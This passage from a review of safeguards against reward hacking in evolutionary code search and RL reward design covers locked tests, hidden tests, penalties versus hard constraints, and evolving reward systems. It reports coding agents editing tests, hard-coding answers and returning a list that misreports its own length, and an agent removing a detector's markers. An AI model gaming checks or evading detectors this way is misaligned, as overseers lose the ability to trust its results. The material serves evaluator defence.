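The most basic defence is to stop candidates from editing the code and files that score them. In *hacktrace* (2026), coding agents that could edit the tests took shortcuts in 593 of 3,040 attempts (19.5%), 570 of them by editing the tests. When the tests were read-only, agents took shortcuts in 37 of 4,000 attempts (0.9%), by hard-coding answers or treating particular inputs as special cases. The two sets of attempts used different problems and prompts, so locking the tests may not explain the whole difference.

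Even a rate of 0.9% can matter in an evolutionary search, which makes many attempts at the same problem. All 37 shortcuts came from 10 of the 125 read-only problems and made up about 12% of the attempts at those 10. A search that made a hundred attempts at one of them would very probably find a shortcut.

Developers also have to protect the settings and data that the scoring code uses. *Progress over Points* (2025) evolves code for training a language model quickly, and candidates may change any part of it. When the evaluator runs a candidate, it substitutes its own data, sequence length and loss function (the formula that measures the model's errors), so a candidate that redefined its errors as zero would gain nothing. Limiting the size of edits may also help. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using AI to improve computer systems, reports that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler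 when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.

An evaluator whose code is locked can still rely on something the candidate controls. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, but it still produced the list in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* that redefined its own "length". Such an exploit is easy to write in Python, where getting a list's length runs a function that belongs to the list. If a candidate returns ten points in a list whose length function always gives 1,000, an evaluator that rewards long lists will record a length of 1,000. A safer evaluator would make the candidate write out its answer as plain text, then count the points in a separate process.

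### Hidden tests

Hidden tests should catch programs that work only on the cases they were built to pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked how well such tests work by giving three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and holding back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. People then reviewed the solutions that any automatic check flagged.

The published percentages imply that nine solutions to the 145 problems with unambiguous tests passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two were reward hacks, three were heuristics that handle many inputs without solving the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that each failed just one hidden test. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise warns that passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove reward hacking.

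Another three heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones. The hidden tests were a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. If the correct answer is 0 for nearly every large input in the collection, a program that always returns 0 for large inputs will probably pass both sets. Catching it would require tests from a different source.

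Language models that read the code did better. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. But the data contained only 12 confirmed hacks, and reviewers only spot-checked the unflagged solutions. The agents' solutions also weren't selected for passing GPT-5's check, as candidates would be in a search that used it as a filter.

Hiding a check doesn't help if candidates control the evidence it reads, as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its detector's markers did.

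### A fresh test for the winner

A held-out test gives an independent result only if it has played no part in choosing the candidate. When developers use it to decide which program to keep or whether to run the search again, it becomes part of the selection process. This happens even if no candidate is exposed to the test questions, because the pass or fail results still influence which candidate is chosen.

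Suppose every run of a search ends with a new exploiting program, and a held-out test catches 90% of such programs. A team that runs the search once has a 10% chance of accepting an exploit. If the team reruns the search after every failure and accepts the first program that passes, the chance of accepting an exploit within ten runs is 65%. The test is as accurate as before, but each rerun gives another exploit a chance to pass.

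A test can also be called "held-out" while openly steering the search. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that decide which parts of a long prompt a language model keeps in memory. The fitness of each program was

$$0.25\,S_1+0.75\,S_2,$$

where $S_1$ is its score on a small sample of a benchmark called RULER and $S_2$ its score on a "held-out" sample. The second sample supplied three-quarters of the fitness, so it could not reveal whether the search had overfitted to it.

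In wider tests, the winning program scored 84.6 on RULER with a Llama model and 88% of the memory discarded, compared with 69.2 for the best existing method tested. But it underperformed on understanding long documents, a different kind of task from the retrieval the search had rewarded.

*Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve the scaffolds around other models, has a stricter rule. Held-out testing starts only after the search has frozen its winner, and no results go back to the model that made the edits. If a winner fails the held-out test and the developers resume the search, they need a new test for the next winner.

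### Penalties and hard constraints

Developers often enforce a rule by subtracting a penalty from the score:

$$\text{Score}-w\cdot\text{Penalty}.$$

If breaking the rule gains 10 points and incurs 3 penalty units, each weighted by $w$, it changes the total by $10-3w$. Breaking the rule therefore raises the total whenever $w$ is below $10/3$, or about 3.33. For example, it adds 1 point when $w=3$ and subtracts 2 when $w=4$.

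A weight of 4 would stop this violation, but not one that gains 100 points for the same 3 units. That violation would still increase the net score until $w$ reaches 33.3. Developers choose the weight before they know which violations the search will find. If a violation can raise the score without limit while its penalty stays fixed, no weight is high enough to stop it.

A hard constraint avoids this problem by rejecting any candidate that breaks the rule, whatever its score. Poudel and colleagues strengthened theirs after a mutation deleted the code that limited how much of the prompt a program could keep. The program kept the whole prompt and got an artificially high score. For programs that select individual tokens, the evaluator now requires exactly the permitted number, with no duplicates, and rejects anything else as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

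Hard constraints can make the search harder, because they don't show which failed attempts were close. One mathematician using AlphaEvolve wanted to slice a set of edges with as few flat cuts as possible. The search easily found solutions with a known number of cuts but got no signal about which attempts at a smaller number were close. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions. The mathematician had already warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them.

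Developers can combine the two methods by using penalties to guide the search and a hard constraint to reject any winner that has violations. The search may still waste time on candidates that break the rule.

### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

By July 2026, any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). The evaluator runs on the customer's own computers, and Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* states that the customer is responsible for designing it. Customers know their own task, but those new to AlphaEvolve may not know how it tends to exploit evaluators.

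Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes three risks and a remedy for each:

| Risk | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|
| The search raises one part of a combined score and ignores the others | Lower that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs |
| Breaking a rule gains more than the penalty costs | Raise the penalty substantially, and if that fails, state in the problem description that violations are invalid whatever their score |
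| A candidate makes the evaluator return a false high score, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data | Use fixed random seeds, and test winners on held-out data after the experiment |

The first remedy may only postpone the problem. In the GRPO experiments with two rewards, giving the easier reward less weight delayed the collapse without preventing it. The written warning in the second remedy affects only the edits that the language model proposes, so the evaluator will still reward any violation that appears anyway. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but they let the search adapt to the cases those seeds generate, so the final test should use different seeds.

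The guidance adds five general checks:

- Reject programs that use certain functions, such as those that access the operating system or run generated code.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable block has not changed.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Treat a program that finishes in microseconds as one that probably hard-coded its answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see.

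These checks take little effort and cover some common exploits. But a list with a false length could pass all five, since it needs none of the forbidden functions, doesn't change the protected code and gives the same output every time. Google Cloud gives no figures on how often the checks succeed.

### What 11 mathematicians found

People can notice exploits that nobody thought to write a check for. The best evidence of how this works in practice comes from *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Google DeepMind's study of AlphaEvolve users. Eleven mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe used the system for three months on research problems of their choice. They created more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on their discoveries. The study draws on interviews with the mathematicians and analysis of their messages and experiment records.

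Participants described a problem in a chat window, and an assistant drafted the problem statement, a starting program and the evaluator. Participants could then try the set-up on a small scale. At this stage, a critique agent looked for reward-hacking patterns that AlphaEvolve's developers had collected from earlier experiments.

Reward hacks remained common in the full runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort. Before committing to a run of several days, participants often did a short exploratory run, looked at the results, changed the set-up and started again.

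The study describes the critique agent as effective at finding common hacks in advance. But it doesn't count the hacks and had no comparison group without the agent, so it can't show how many the agent prevented. The conditions also favoured human inspection, because the participants were experts who often knew what answer to expect, could ask AlphaEvolve's developers for help, and had no strict limits on computing. A team paying for every run might be more inclined to accept the first impressive score.

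People can't read every program in a long run. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a second agent reads the code of each program that passes the evaluator, and the system bars suspected hacks from becoming parents. This can stop an exploit before it spreads, whereas someone who reads only the winning program finds it afterwards. But the second agent is part of the selection process, so later programs can still inherit exploits it misses.

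### Revising the reward during training

A fixed evaluator may work well at first but fail later, once training has produced answers its designers did not anticipate. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore revises the evaluator during training. Variation and selection change the reward system, which consists of the criteria, the way a judge model scores each one and the formula that combines the scores. The model itself learns through GRPO, which uses gradients, so the method is only partly gradient-free.

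Every five training steps, EvoRS goes through the following procedure:

1. A designer model, GPT-5.4, reads recent answers and their scores and looks for a fault, such as high rewards for padded answers.
2. It proposes several limited changes to the reward system.
3. The program rescores the same recent answers with the current system and with each alternative.
4. It adopts the alternative that best corrects the fault while preserving scores on good answers and useful differences between answers. If none is an improvement, it keeps the current system.

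In one writing run, the designer noticed that answers containing unfilled placeholders and word-count tags still got high rewards. The program was then changed to multiply the main score by a guard, a number between 0 and 1. A guard of 0 removes the whole reward however high the main score is, which a subtracted penalty does not.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play with EvoRS and four other reward systems. Three separate judge models scored output quality out of 100. An auditor model measured the percentage of writing answers, and of the model's role-play turns, that contained known kinds of reward hacking.

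| Reward system | Writing quality | Writing hacks | Role-play quality | Role-play hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| RLAIF (one fixed set of criteria) | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| RaR (fixed criteria for each prompt) | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| RLER (adds criteria during training) | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| OpenRS (new criteria for each comparison) | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
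| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

Only EvoRS reduced reward hacking below its starting level. Its gain in role-play quality is also substantial, but its lead in writing quality could be due to chance. It beat RaR on 502 writing tasks and lost to it on 463, and two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

Li and colleagues tested whether the reward system had to keep changing by taking the final version from one EvoRS run and using it unchanged throughout a new one. Compared with EvoRS, quality was lower, at 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for role-play. Role-play hacks rose to 7.2%, but writing hacks fell slightly, to 5.4%. The benefit of continual revision is therefore clearest in role-play.

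The hack rates may also miss new kinds of hack that emerged during training, because the researchers listed the kinds to count by examining the untrained model's outputs. They made the list before comparing the methods, which prevented them from choosing categories that favoured EvoRS.

### Raising the standard of comparison

In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a judge model to compare each of its answers with an opponent's answer to the same prompt. The model earned 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. To prevent it from winning through length, any answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's automatically earned 0.

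The three opponents were other Qwen models, each with an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess. The model's own rating $R$ rises when it wins more often than the ratings predict. The program picks an opponent with rating $R_k$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-|R-R_k|/T}.$$

The model starts with a rating of 1350, and the opponents start at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T=200$, the initial probabilities of meeting each opponent are about 79%, 18% and 4%. As the model's rating rises, it meets the stronger opponents more often. The table shows results after 500 training steps. AlpacaEval figures are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench is a ten-point scale.

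| Training method | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 33.6 | 7.84 |
| Fixed reward model | 49.0 | 37.4 | 7.79 |
| Always against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 | 35.8 | 7.99 |
| Always against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2 | 35.6 | 7.89 |
| Always against Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 34.3 | 7.86 |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.2 | 38.0 | 7.82 |

Elo-Evolve tied for the best AlpacaEval win rate and led after the adjustment for length. On MT-Bench, it scored 8.04 after 300 steps but finished slightly below the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to a decline in Qwen3-8B, which was by then the main opponent. Their explanation can't be right as stated, because the program used answers that Qwen3-8B had written before training began. The decline they cite, from 8.15 to 7.86, is in a model trained only against those answers. Further training against the same answers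 and judge may have stopped helping.

The judge stayed the same throughout, so stronger opponents could not correct its mistakes. In a separate test on creative writing, it agreed with experts about which of two texts was better 55% to 64% of the time, depending on how far apart the experts had rated them. Guessing would give 50%. A model trained against this judge may learn to win comparisons without writing better answers.

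### When both sides share an error

Revising the evaluator can also fail if the evaluator and the model make the same mistake. If every language model in EvoRS overrated confident answers with invented statistics, the trained model would learn to write such answers and the judge would reward them. The designer would find no fault to correct, and the final quality scores would go up. Rescoring the same answers would not help, because nothing in the process would identify them as bad.

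Wang and colleagues give some evidence for this concern in their survey of reward hacking. They cite work on URPO, which trains one model both to answer and to judge. Rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and they conclude that such systems need human preference data from outside the loop. They also describe methods that train the evaluator against the model's latest exploits. This can repair weaknesses without new human labels at every step, but the evaluator still needs some independent evidence of which answers are bad.

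That evidence can come from independent tests or proofs for programs and mathematics, but for writing it has to come mainly from people. In a small check of this kind in EvoRS, people labelled 60 outputs for reward hacking and agreed with two of the automatic auditors in 88% and 90% of cases. This agreement supports the hack rates but not the quality scores, which still depend on language models.

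Human data can have shared biases, such as the preference for length that reward ensembles inherit. It also loses its independence if developers consult the same labels at every revision, because they will tend to keep the changes that score well on those labels. Developers therefore have to hold out some of the human judgments until training is over.
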